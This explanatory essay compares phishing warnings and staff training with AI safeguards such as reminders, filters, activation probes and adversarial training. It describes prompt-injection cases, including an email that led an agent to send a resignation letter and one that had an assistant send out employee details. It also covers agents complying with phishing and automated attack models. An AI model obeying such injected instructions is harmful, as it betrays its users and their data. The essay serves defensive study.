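# Do lessons from warning and training people apply to AI safeguards?

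## What is being compared?

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a message that looks like ordinary business to get the reader to hand over a password, a payment or a confidential file. Suppose an employee receives such an email, apparently from a colleague who needs an access code before Monday. The mail program's detector gives it a suspicious score, but not one high enough to block it, so the program shows a coloured banner above the text warning that the message may be dangerous. The employee, who may or may not read the banner, then decides what to do.

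The same email can also go to an AI agent, meaning a language model that can act on someone's behalf as well as answer questions. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave agents each email's sender, subject, body and links and had them pick one of eight actions. Four counted as safe: report, archive, ignore and unsubscribe. The others included replying, clicking a link and providing information. Six agents took a safe action on every phishing email from older public collections. When the researchers tuned new emails against each agent's behaviour, four of the six did far worse. Among nine further agents, four caught fewer than 10% of such emails and complied with more than 45% of the malicious requests. Unless someone checks the agent's choice afterwards, nothing prevents an unsafe one from causing harm. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) points out that when a model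 decides what to do with an email, rather than only giving advice about it, a miss is already a completed security failure.

Researchers have studied how warnings and training affect employees since at least the mid-2000s. They have studied AI agents for only a few years, so they may look to the employee research for lessons. Whether those lessons apply depends on which features of the two cases correspond. The cases look more alike than they are because people use the words "warnings" and "training" for both.

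### How organisations protect people

A just-in-time warning is a message that a person sees at the moment of a risky decision. These warnings exist because automatic detection is imperfect. A mail filter that catches more phishing also produces more false positives, which are harmless messages or requests that a safeguard blocks or flags. *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual compromise, in which mail systems deliver doubtful messages with a warning and leave the final decision to the user. Readers often overlook passive warnings, such as a static bar above the email. Active warnings interrupt readers and require a response. Both kinds can lead to habituation, which means that a person responds less to a warning after seeing it repeatedly.

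The other protection is training beforehand, either through a course or through embedded training, which sends people simulated phishing emails and shows a lesson to anyone who clicks. Cau and colleagues note that some critics think these simulations damage trust between employees and security teams. People have to remember their training until a real attack comes. A warning doesn't rely on memory, but the person has to notice it. In both cases the person still makes the decision.

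### Weights, context and system prompt

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers set in training that determine how it responds. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University, describes the training process. The model predicts the next word of an existing text, the training program compares the prediction with the real word, and a mathematical procedure called backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the real word more likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing a sentence about a woman who, instead of turning left, turned some other way. Early in training, the model's predictions are nearly random. After millions of sentences, it becomes more likely to predict plausible endings such as "right", "around" or "back".

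A released model still predicts text, but its weights are frozen, meaning they no longer change. It computes how likely each possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) is from the text so far, picks one with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A developer may later use conversations to train a new version, but a conversation does not change the model that produced it.

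Any information the model has about a particular case must therefore come from its context, which is all the text it reads before producing its next output. For an email agent, that includes the user's request, the emails it has opened, the results of earlier steps and its own output so far. When a chat product seems to remember last week's conversation, software has usually placed notes about that conversation in the context.

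The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions and comes at the start of the context. Anthropic publishes the core text of the Claude apps' system prompts in *System Prompts*. The April 2026 text for Claude Opus 4.7 covers emoji, financial advice and child safety, among other topics. In September 2026 the software developer Simon Willison described further blocks that follow the core text, depending on which features a session uses. Anthropic had not published some of these blocks.

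*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (weights) and architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under this definition, the system prompt is part of the system but not the model, so an operator can change the prompt without changing the model.

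### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often mix up the names of the two kinds of attack that matter here. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to break its developer's rules, such as the rule against helping with chemical weapons. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in outside content, that diverts a model from its user's task. Willison (2024), who named prompt injection, insists that the two are different because an injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text. A user who jailbreaks a model is the attacker, whereas the user in a prompt injection is usually the victim and may never see the injected instructions.

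OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a real case, which outside researchers reported in 2025. It was an email in the style of a routine follow-up on a work project, with instructions in it for the recipient's AI assistant to send an employee's details to an outside address. In testing it worked 50% of the time. That figure is an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of target tasks, on which an attack works. (The two versions can differ a great deal, since an attacker who fails on most attempts may still succeed once on most tasks.)

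A language model may follow instructions in an attacker's email because it has no built-in division between commands and data, David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A well-built database program keeps the two apart, so nothing a visitor types into a form can run as a command. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email as one run of tokens, from which it predicts the next. Developers can train a model to give some parts more weight, or mark which parts are data, but David C regards these as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that lacks it, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness.

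The comparison with people is appealing partly because attacks on AI agents can resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit and pressure. OpenAI says the most effective real prompt injections increasingly do, and it likens an agent to a customer-service worker whom callers try to mislead. Tan and colleagues excluded explicit overrides and fake system commands from their test emails, leaving persuasion of the sort that an employee might also receive.

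### Two families of AI safeguard

Training-time hardening means changing a model's weights so that it resists attacks by itself. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gemini. Staff and outside researchers find and catalogue new attacks, a program generates many variants of each, and developers use the enlarged set to train the model to ignore embedded commands more reliably while still doing what the user asked. OpenAI credits safety training with defeating most of the attempts it knows of to extract private information through ChatGPT.

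An inference-time safeguard is any protection that acts during inference, that is, while the trained model is running. These safeguards usually work together with those built in by training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, including many of the most effective kinds, against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time when the model had only its training to protect it, and 4.4% of the time when filters were added.

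That result is about filters, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to inference-time safeguards in general. Reminders, filters and probes all act while the model runs, but they work in quite different ways.

**A reminder** is text that software adds to the model's context. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes one called "security thought reinforcement", which places instructions around the content of an email or document to keep the model on the user's task and stop it from following commands in that content. Anthropic has a set of reminders for Claude, and a classifier triggers some of them when a user's message looks problematic. One reminder, for long conversations, is added to the end of the user's message. Anthropic instructs Claude to act on it where it is relevant and otherwise to continue normally. Because a reminder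 only adds tokens to the context, it can make continuations more or less likely but cannot rule any out.

**A filter** is a classifier that checks inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. In Google's email assistant, classifiers check the material that a request draws on for malicious instructions. Depending on what they find, the system removes the bad part or withholds the whole response. The main model plays no part in this decision. A filter may even run on the same underlying model as the one it guards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge requests addressed to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The filter was still a separate check because it ran separately, with its own instructions and a single question to answer.

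**A probe** reads the model's activations, which are the long lists of intermediate numbers the model computes for every token. Kramár and colleagues took activations from a layer in the middle of the network and trained a small classifier on them, using examples of harmful and harmless requests. The simplest version multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds up the products for each token and averages the sums over all the tokens. If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Google has put probes of this general type into Gemini. Anthropic uses one as a first screen. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

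### Which of these resembles a warning?

Only the reminder works like a warning to a person. The banner on an employee's email advises the person who is about to decide, and that person may ignore it. A reminder enters the context of the model that is about to decide, and the model may still produce the forbidden action. A filter takes the decision away from the model. Its nearest human counterpart is the mail gateway, the server that stops a message before anyone sees it, and findings about how people respond to warnings have no obvious bearing on a gateway. A probe has no good human counterpart, since no employer can read a measure of suspicion directly from an employee's brain.

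Google DeepMind (2025) draws a similar line between defences against injection that change the prompt and classifiers that check inputs or outputs. Real products often combine the two. When a classifier triggers one of Anthropic's reminders, the classifier does the detecting but the model still decides what to do. The doubtful email got its banner in the same way. The comparison depends on what happens after detection.

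Even the reminder only partly matches a mail program's banner. The mail program shows its banner outside the message, where the sender cannot write. The reminder is part of the same sequence of tokens as everything else, so a user can type something that looks like one. Anthropic warns Claude about this and promises that genuine reminders will never loosen Claude's restrictions.

One measure puts a person back into the AI system. Google's assistant asks the user to confirm certain risky operations, such as deleting calendar events. This is closer to a manager's countersignature than to a warning for the model, and it is vulnerable to approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many similar requests approve new ones without reading them.

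| Human measure | Nearest AI counterpart | Who decides | What persists afterwards | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time warning | Reminder in the context | The person; the model itself | The person keeps a memory, and perhaps habituation; the reminder lasts only as long as it stays in the context | The person, in attention; the operator, in extra text to process |
| Prior training, including embedded training | Training-time hardening | The person; the model itself | Whatever the person remembers; changed weights, until the next version | The employer and its staff, in working time; the developer, for each round of training |
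| Mail gateway | Filter | The gateway; the filter | No change in the reader; no change in the model's weights | The operator, for each check; anyone whose harmless message or request it blocks |
| No close match | Probe | A threshold, or a stronger filter behind it | No change in the model's weights | The operator, though little per request |
| Countersignature by a manager | User confirmation of a risky action | The manager; the user | The approver's habits, including approval fatigue | The approver, in time and attention |

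The matches in this table may fail at five points. People can forget their training or learn from a narrow escape, whereas a model's frozen weights do not change in use. Unlike filters, people habituate to warnings. A reminder or system prompt is subject to context dilution, in which an instruction or warning sign weakens as other text in the context grows. Running safeguards uses computation, adds delay and produces false positives, and these burdens differ from those that warnings and courses place on an employer. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence, can keep trying against a model that stays the same between attempts.

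## What does the evidence on people show?

Companies adopted embedded training after laboratory experiments and small field studies found that it helped people recognise phishing. Larger trials have since found much smaller effects, and one found harm. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) still describes heated debate over the value of simulated phishing. Warnings are better regarded, but researchers have tested them under more favourable conditions.

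### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial at a large Californian healthcare organisation. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent its staff simulated phishing emails. The researchers removed inactive accounts, which left 19,789 people. Each employee received one email a month, based on one of ten lures, or stories designed to get people to click. Anyone who clicked the link failed.

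Employees were randomly assigned to five groups that determined what they would see after clicking. Four groups of nearly 4,000 people each were assigned different lessons. The lesson was either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions, and it was either generic or used the email the person had just fallen for. The fifth group, a control group of about the same size, saw an error page that did not mention phishing.

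Training helped a little. The odds of failing were 9.5% lower in the trained groups than in the control group, and the average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. With so many people in the trial, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be luck. But it is small beside the gaps between one lure and another, as a selection of the lures shows:

| Lure | Control group: share who clicked | Trained groups: lowest and highest share |
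|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

No training format consistently did best. On the vacation policy email, which fooled the most people, one trained group did slightly worse than the control group.

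The staff also had to take an online security course every year, on different dates, so in any given month some had just finished it and others had last taken it long before. Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently people had taken the course and how often they failed, which suggests that the course did not give strong protection that later wore off. But because the course was compulsory, nobody knows how staff who had never taken it would have done.

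In the median campaign only 10% of recipients clicked, so the other 90% received no embedded training. Many of them needed it, because over 56% of the staff clicked at least once during the eight months. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only about 24%. People completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated lessons does not seem to be the reason so few finished. Ho and colleagues think it more likely that people treat security as secondary to the task at hand.

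In the trial's most encouraging result, people who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than people in the interactive groups who had not finished one. This difference may be a selection effect rather than a result of the lesson. The trial assigned interactive lessons at random, but employees chose whether to finish them. Those who answered every question when they could have closed the page were probably more careful than most, and might have failed less often even without the lesson.

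Ho and colleagues argue against this reading. If finishing a lesson were merely a mark of careful people, those who finished a static lesson should also have failed less, and they did not. The argument is fair, but people can finish a static lesson by scrolling down and pressing a button, while the interactive lesson requires an answer to every question. Finishing the interactive lesson may therefore single out careful people more sharply. Ho and colleagues leave the matter open. Settling it would take a trial that also randomly assigns who has to finish the lesson.

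### Why other studies found more, or less

Some reports of training show much better results than this. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) analyses more than 420,000 simulated phishing emails that a consulting company sent over a year and a half. The click rate fell from 19% to 10% as training went on. The data are observational, with no randomised control group, so it is hard to tell whether people learned or the emails got easier to spot. In San Diego, changing the lure alone could move the click rate by almost 30 percentage points.

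Laboratory studies have a different weakness. Their volunteers pay attention to the lesson because they came for it. Ho and colleagues mention one experiment in which people spent 15 minutes on the lesson. Training at work might therefore do much more if employees could not close the page.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm, where training was compulsory and came before the simulated email. One group watched videos and took a quiz, a second group also did interactive exercises, and a control group was trained only after the study. Each person then received one simulated email within three months. Neither kind of training made a statistically significant difference to how many people clicked or how many reported the email. The click rate rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0%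 for hard ones, as graded on the Phish Scale, which the US standards agency NIST bases on an email's telltale errors and how well it fits the recipient's usual work. The firm allowed only a small control group, so the trial could have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego, but a large benefit looks unlikely, even when training is compulsory.

One trial found that training made employees more susceptible to phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the participants were sent to a training page if they fell for an email, and the other half were not. The half with training clicked 3,593 times and took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password. The half without training clicked 3,087 times and took 2,155 dangerous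 actions. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the training page agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some employees may have thought the page meant that the company had just blocked a real attack, but this explanation is tentative because at most 151 people completed the questionnaire. Reading the page was also voluntary, so the result does not show that a lesson people actually study would do harm.

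### The lesson or the reminder?

It is odd that embedded training helps at all if people barely read the lesson. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of its parts. Their 4,554 participants worked for a large Swiss company and received three simulated phishing emails in six weeks. A person failed by entering a password on the fake website. In one group, people who failed went straight to a training page. In another, they got no lesson, only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, which threatened compulsory training after a second failure. People in the control group did not learn that they had failed.

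Among people who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group failed all three tests, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who got the threat. These percentages represent very few people, about ten, one and two respectively. The training and the threat did not differ significantly in how often people gave away passwords, but the threatened employees clicked on fewer links. Giving people both brought no significant further gain.

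Interviews with 25 of the employees support the same conclusion. Almost all of those who had seen the training page admitted that they had not gone through it, some because they lacked time and others because they saw at a glance that they had failed a test. They valued the periodic reminder that phishing exists. They mostly knew the signs of a phishing email already but had not been thinking about them. Lain and colleagues conclude in the 2024 study that the benefit comes from the reminder and that the content adds little. But they never tested a reminder without a lesson or a threat, and an email copied to an employee's manager may work as much by embarrassing the employee as by reminding them.

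The researchers also found that a lesson the next morning worked about as well as an immediate one. Mandatory training did not detectably help people who had failed twice, and promising employees a box of chocolates did not get more of them to report phishing.

If most of the benefit comes from the reminder, it makes sense to send it to everyone. *Falling for “fake” phishing* (University of South Florida, 2025) describes three field experiments, published in *MIS Quarterly*, that did so. Thousands of people received simulated phishing emails. Some saw a lesson as soon as they clicked. In other groups, everyone, including people who had not clicked, got a message some days later explaining the test. The message to everyone worked better, and people stayed more alert for months. Gert-Jan de Vreede, one of the researchers, suggests in Stevens Institute of Technology's *Casting a Wider Net to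 Detect Phishing Scams* that people who have just failed feel embarrassed and defensive, and so take in less. That may be right, but the wider reach could also explain the result, since most people didn't click and may do so next time. The participants were students, so employees might respond differently. KnowBe4, which sells phishing simulations, supplied the software and helped to fund the work.

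Research on misinformation comes closer to testing a reminder alone. An accuracy prompt gets people to think about whether news is true before they decide what to share, for instance by having them rate one headline, but it doesn't teach them how to tell. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled 20 of their group's experiments with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by about 10% relative to the control groups. The effect is modest, and saying in a survey that you would share a headline is different from deciding what to do with an email at work. Still, the result supports the idea that people often have the knowledge they need but don't use it.

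### How fast training fades

Ho and colleagues also reviewed studies that retested people some time after a course. In several of them, quiz scores rose right after training but four to five months later were no better than before it. In another, the gain had disappeared after one month. These results come mostly from tests of knowledge. Since recent training made no difference to clicks in San Diego, some of the knowledge that fades may never have reduced clicks.

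Watchfulness may fade sooner than knowledge. The 2024 study offers this as a reason why trials of embedded training disagree. The 2022 trial spread eight emails over 15 months, whereas the 2024 trial sent three in six weeks. If failing a test puts people on guard for a few weeks, only the 2024 trial would detect the effect. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing trials that differed in other ways, and it is hard to reconcile with the student experiments, where the benefit lasted for months.

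Psychologists have studied fading more closely in work on inoculation, which shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. Inoculation by text or video could still be effective after a month, while the effect of a game seemed to wear off sooner. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson strengthened the protection after it had begun to fade. Forgetting therefore seems to explain much of the fading, at least for this kind of lesson, and a short repetition can partly reverse it.

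### What warnings can do

Warnings don't rely on people's memory, and Lain and colleagues tested them alongside training in a 2022 trial. A third of the participants saw a short warning above every simulated phishing email, a third saw a longer one that listed what was suspicious, and a third saw none. People without warnings clicked 3,964 times, those with short warnings 1,427 times, and those with long warnings 1,289 times. The groups were almost equal in size, and people clicked on about 10% of emails without a warning and between 3% and 4% of those with one. The difference between short and long warnings was not statistically significant.

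Getting people to look at a warning may matter more than how much it explains. Petelka, Berens and colleagues, in *Restricting the Link*, recruited 1,320 people online and asked them to check whether the links in 15 emails worked. Three of the emails were phishing. Participants who saw no warning clicked 87.5% of the phishing links, and those who saw one clicked 43.9%. The warnings differed in two respects:

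- Some used "focused attention", which disables the link in the email so that anyone who wants to continue has to click the true address inside the warning. Participants clicked 38.5% of phishing links with this device and 49.2% without it.
- Some used a delay, which blocked the link for two to five seconds. The rates were 42.2% with a delay and 50.5% without. There was no clear evidence that longer delays worked better than shorter ones.

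Warnings with both devices lowered the rate to 37.5%. The absolute rates are surely higher than they would be in ordinary life, because the task encouraged clicking and 59% of participants felt safe clicking in a research study. The differences between the designs are more reliable.

Petelka and colleagues also attached a warning to one harmless email. With focused attention, people clicked its link 32.8% of the time, less often than they clicked the phishing links in the same condition. The order of the emails may partly explain this, since the false alarm came after the three real ones. Still, many participants seem to have obeyed the warning without using it to judge the address, which protects people when the detector is right but loses them a harmless email when it is wrong.

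Better explanations might help people to tell the difference. Cau and colleagues compared warning explanations written by two language models with expert explanations from an earlier experiment. Some explanations named the suspicious feature of the email, and others described what would have made the email look safe. Each version was shown to 150 of the 750 participants. Those who saw the models' explanations clicked between 7.5% and 14.6% of the phishing links, depending on the model and the style, but no version was reliably better than another. Groups of 150 may be too small to detect moderate differences. Every participant also saw some explanation, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether explanations help at all. Cau and colleagues cite earlier work in which warnings with an explanation led to fewer clicks than warnings without one, but the long warnings in the 2022 trial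 are evidence against such a benefit.

### Do warnings beat training?

People often summarize this research as showing that warnings work and training doesn't. The 2022 trial supports this best because it tested both on the same staff with the same emails. Warnings cut clicks by about two thirds, while training raised them by about a sixth.

But the warning appeared on the email that people were judging, while the lesson had to carry over from an earlier email, perhaps months before, and went only to people who had failed that earlier test. The company also put a warning on every simulated phishing email and on no other message, not even the doubtful ones that its mail filter let through. In effect, the trial tested warnings from a detector that never missed a phishing email or raised a false alarm. Real detectors make both errors, and employees most need training for the phishing emails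 that arrive without a warning.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the detector. Let *d* be the share of phishing emails that it flags. People in the 2022 trial clicked on about 10.1% of emails without a warning and 3.6% of those with a short one. The overall click rate would then be:

10.1% × (1 − *d*) + 3.6% × *d*

With a perfect detector, the rate would be 3.6%. With one that flags half of the phishing emails, it would be about 6.9%. The detector would have to flag roughly a quarter of them to match the 1.7 points that training gained in San Diego, so on these numbers warnings help more than training unless the detector is very poor. The calculation may overstate the benefit of warnings, because it assumes that people treat an email without a banner just as they did before. If they come to trust such emails more, the real result will be worse. The calculation also combines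 two organisations that used different lures, so the one-quarter figure is only approximate.

Even in the fifteen-month trial, each participant saw at most eight warnings, or about one every two months. That is too few to reveal much habituation, which other experiments have studied directly. The experiments on design and explanations showed each person a handful of warnings. None of these researchers later removed the warnings to test whether people had learned anything from them.

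The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that, once software has flagged a suspicious email, warning the recipient prevents more clicks than earlier training does, at least while warnings are rare. Warnings can't help with emails the software misses, and the effect of embedded training on those ranges from a small benefit to some harm. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, the researchers recommend spending training money instead on two-factor authentication and on password managers that work only on the correct website. Neither requires the employee to recognise a phishing email.

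### What one could test on models

Some of these regularities would be worth looking for in AI models, even if the causes turn out to be different.

In people, the choice of lure mattered more than the choice of training. To check for a similar pattern in AI, a tester can run the same attacks against a model with and without a safeguard, and see whether the attack success rate (the share of attempts that work) varies more between attacks than between the two versions. If it does, an average over all attacks is a poor measure of protection, because a different mix of attacks would change it. The unprotected version serves the same purpose as the control group in the San Diego trial.

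In people, long warnings did no better than short ones, and a threat did about as well as a lesson. The matching experiment on AI gives one copy of a model a brief reminder, another a detailed one, and a third some neutral text of the same length. If the brief reminder works as well as the detailed one, and both work better than the neutral text, the model already had the relevant knowledge and the reminder prompted the model to use it.

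People also heeded false warnings, so a test of reminders has to include harmless emails. Otherwise a model that refuses everything after a reminder would get a perfect score.

The finding that effects fade is harder to apply to AI models, because frozen weights do not change over time. A tester would have to vary something else, such as the further training a developer gives the model after hardening it, or how much text separates a reminder from the decision.

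## Does a model's training fade, and can it learn from an attack?

Phishing courses and training-time hardening both start from a collection of past attacks. Employees have to read about those attacks, understand the lesson and remember it when a real email arrives. A model's training program gives it each attack, scores its response and adjusts its weights to make a better response more likely. After many rounds, the developer copies the new weights to all the machines that run the product. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such update to Atlas's browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. The update reached every Atlas user without requiring them to study anything.

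### What adversarial training minimises

In adversarial training, the developer hardens a model against the most damaging attacks it can find. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trace the method to research on image classifiers from 2014 and 2017. The usual statement of its aim is:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *a* in *A* of *L*(*θ*, *a*(*x*), *y*) ]

The expression is easiest to read from the inside outwards.

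- *x* is an input without an attack, such as a request to summarise an inbox together with the emails in it, and *y* is the response the developer wants.
- *a* is an attack, meaning some change to the input, and *a*(*x*) is the input after that change. *A* is the set of all changes the attacker could make. An outsider can write the text of an email, for example, but can't rewrite the system prompt.
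- *L* is the loss, a number that is high when a model with weights *θ* is unlikely to give the response *y*.
- "max over *a* in *A*" picks the attack that makes the loss highest for this input and these weights.
- E is the average over all the inputs the developer cares about.
- "min over *θ*" means adjusting the weights until that average is as low as possible.

For a jailbreak, *x* is a harmful request, the attack is a disguise for it, and *y* is a refusal.

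The training objective takes the maximum over attacks for each task before averaging across tasks, so a model does well only if it withstands the worst attack on each one. Which attack is worst depends on the model's weights, so whenever training fixes one weakness, a different attack becomes the worst and the developer has to search again.

Nobody can compute this maximum for a language model, because *A* contains every text an attacker might write. Developers have to replace the maximum with something they can compute, and hardening methods differ mainly in the replacement used.

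### Training on a fixed list

The simplest replacement is a list of attacks that the developer draws up in advance. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) uses such a list to make models more resistant to prompt injection, building on two earlier methods, StruQ and SecAlign.

StruQ addresses the missing division between commands and data by giving outside content its own message type. The software marks where that content begins and ends, and nothing in an email can produce a genuine marker. The markers achieve little until the model has learned to respect them, and SecAlign trains it to do so. SecAlign takes ordinary exercises, each an instruction with some data to work on, and inserts an unrelated instruction into the data. Each exercise has two sample answers, one to the real instruction and one to the inserted instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely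 relative to the second, while another term in the loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

This worked against the attacks but unintentionally taught models to ignore whatever instruction came last, because SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. In agent tasks, the last instruction is often the user's own request. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B with planted instructions at the end, then tested it on AgentDojo, a collection of everyday agent tasks. With no attack present, it completed 15.5% of the tasks, down from 59.8% before this training.

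Their own method, Meta SecAlign, puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. It also uses the model's own answers from before hardening as sample answers, so that training doesn't push the model towards another model's style. The share of completed tasks rose to 84.5%, and the attack success rate, here the share of test cases in which the injection worked, fell from 14.7% before hardening to 1.9%.

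Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily protect it better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden, who ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks where simple attacks had already succeeded against the original. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think this is partly because the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, so thousands of examples taught the model little more than a handful would have.

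### Searching for attacks during training

The alternative is to keep looking for the worst attack while the weights change. Wallace and colleagues did this at OpenAI with GPT-Red, a language model built only to attack other models. In each round, the software picks a task and a place where an outsider could plausibly write text, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red tries drafts on a defending model and submits one. It earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns a reward for resisting and finishing its task. Training then updates both models' weights. As the defender improves, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

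In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders became more robust, and improved faster, when they trained against an attacker that was also learning than when they trained against a frozen one. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but a varied group of defenders pushed it to look for each one's weakness.

Wallace and colleagues then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. They trained it on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on some kinds of task that they had left out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best one. This is good evidence that it learned more than a list of specific attacks, although a model that could withstand the strongest possible attack would have resisted them all.

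### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train a model without searching for attacks. A harmful request can be disguised in any number of ways, but they reason that the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) will be similar whenever it produces the harmful answer, so their method trains on the activations.

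It uses two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. On the harmful set, the loss is the cosine similarity between the new model's activations and the original's, with negative values counted as zero. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the new activations away from those that produced the harmful answer. On the ordinary set, the loss is the distance between the two models' activations, so training keeps them close together. If a jailbreak gets the trained model to start a harmful answer, the text should become incoherent or turn into a refusal.

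Zou and colleagues measured how often a small Mistral model complied with harmful requests, averaging over nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack. The rate was 76.7% with ordinary refusal training, 31.7% with adversarial training against one kind of attack, and 9.8% with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers generalized beyond their training examples, but Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note in *Rapid Response* that attackers publicly broke the method within hours of its release.

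### What frozen weights reverse

Training a model avoids two of the main problems with training people. People left most of the lessons in San Diego unfinished, but a model can't leave its training unfinished, because the training program changes its weights directly. The effects of training also don't fade between releases. A model that resists a certain email in January will resist it equally well in June if the rest of the context is the same.

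A model can absorb all of its training and still learn the wrong lesson, as some of SecAlign's models did when they learned to ignore the user. Training can therefore make a model worse at its ordinary work, whereas an employee who skips a course goes on working normally.

Frozen weights also have a serious disadvantage. If an email fools a deployed agent on Monday, the same email is just as likely to fool it on Tuesday, though it may happen to fail because the model picks its words with some randomness. Every other copy of that model has the same weakness, whereas an email that deceives one employee may not deceive a more suspicious colleague.

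A person may have the advantage of remembering an earlier attack, but trials of embedded training disagree on whether a lesson after a failure helps at all. Both people and models depend on somebody noticing that an attack has worked. A person who finds out can change at once, while a model has to wait for its developer to update it.

### How developers supply the missing learning

OpenAI's update to Atlas came from a system that tries to find attacks before criminals do. The company trained a language model to look for prompt injections, using reinforcement learning to reward it for attacks that work and so make it more likely to produce them. Before settling on an attack, this automated attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which returns everything the browser agent would do in response, including its private reasoning. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its automated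 attacker will stay ahead of them.

In one demonstration, the attacker produced an email that was placed in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains updated models on it, prioritizing the attacks that still work. OpenAI can also use the record of the attack to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. It does not expect this to ever solve prompt injection completely.

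GPT-Red is the successor to this attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the work, reports that the new attacker found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in one test, compared with 13% for human testers. Each new release has new weights, so a developer also has to check that old repairs still work. For GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

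Developers can also update the filter without changing the model. Peng and colleagues tested how few examples this takes. For each of six families of jailbreak, they took one successful example and had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on it. They then trained the filter on these variations together with harmless requests. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that worked) fell more than 240-fold on further attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on altered versions that were not in the filter's training data. Much of the improvement came from the variations. Across both sorts of attack, about 12% of attempts succeeded when the filter was trained only on the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of variations.

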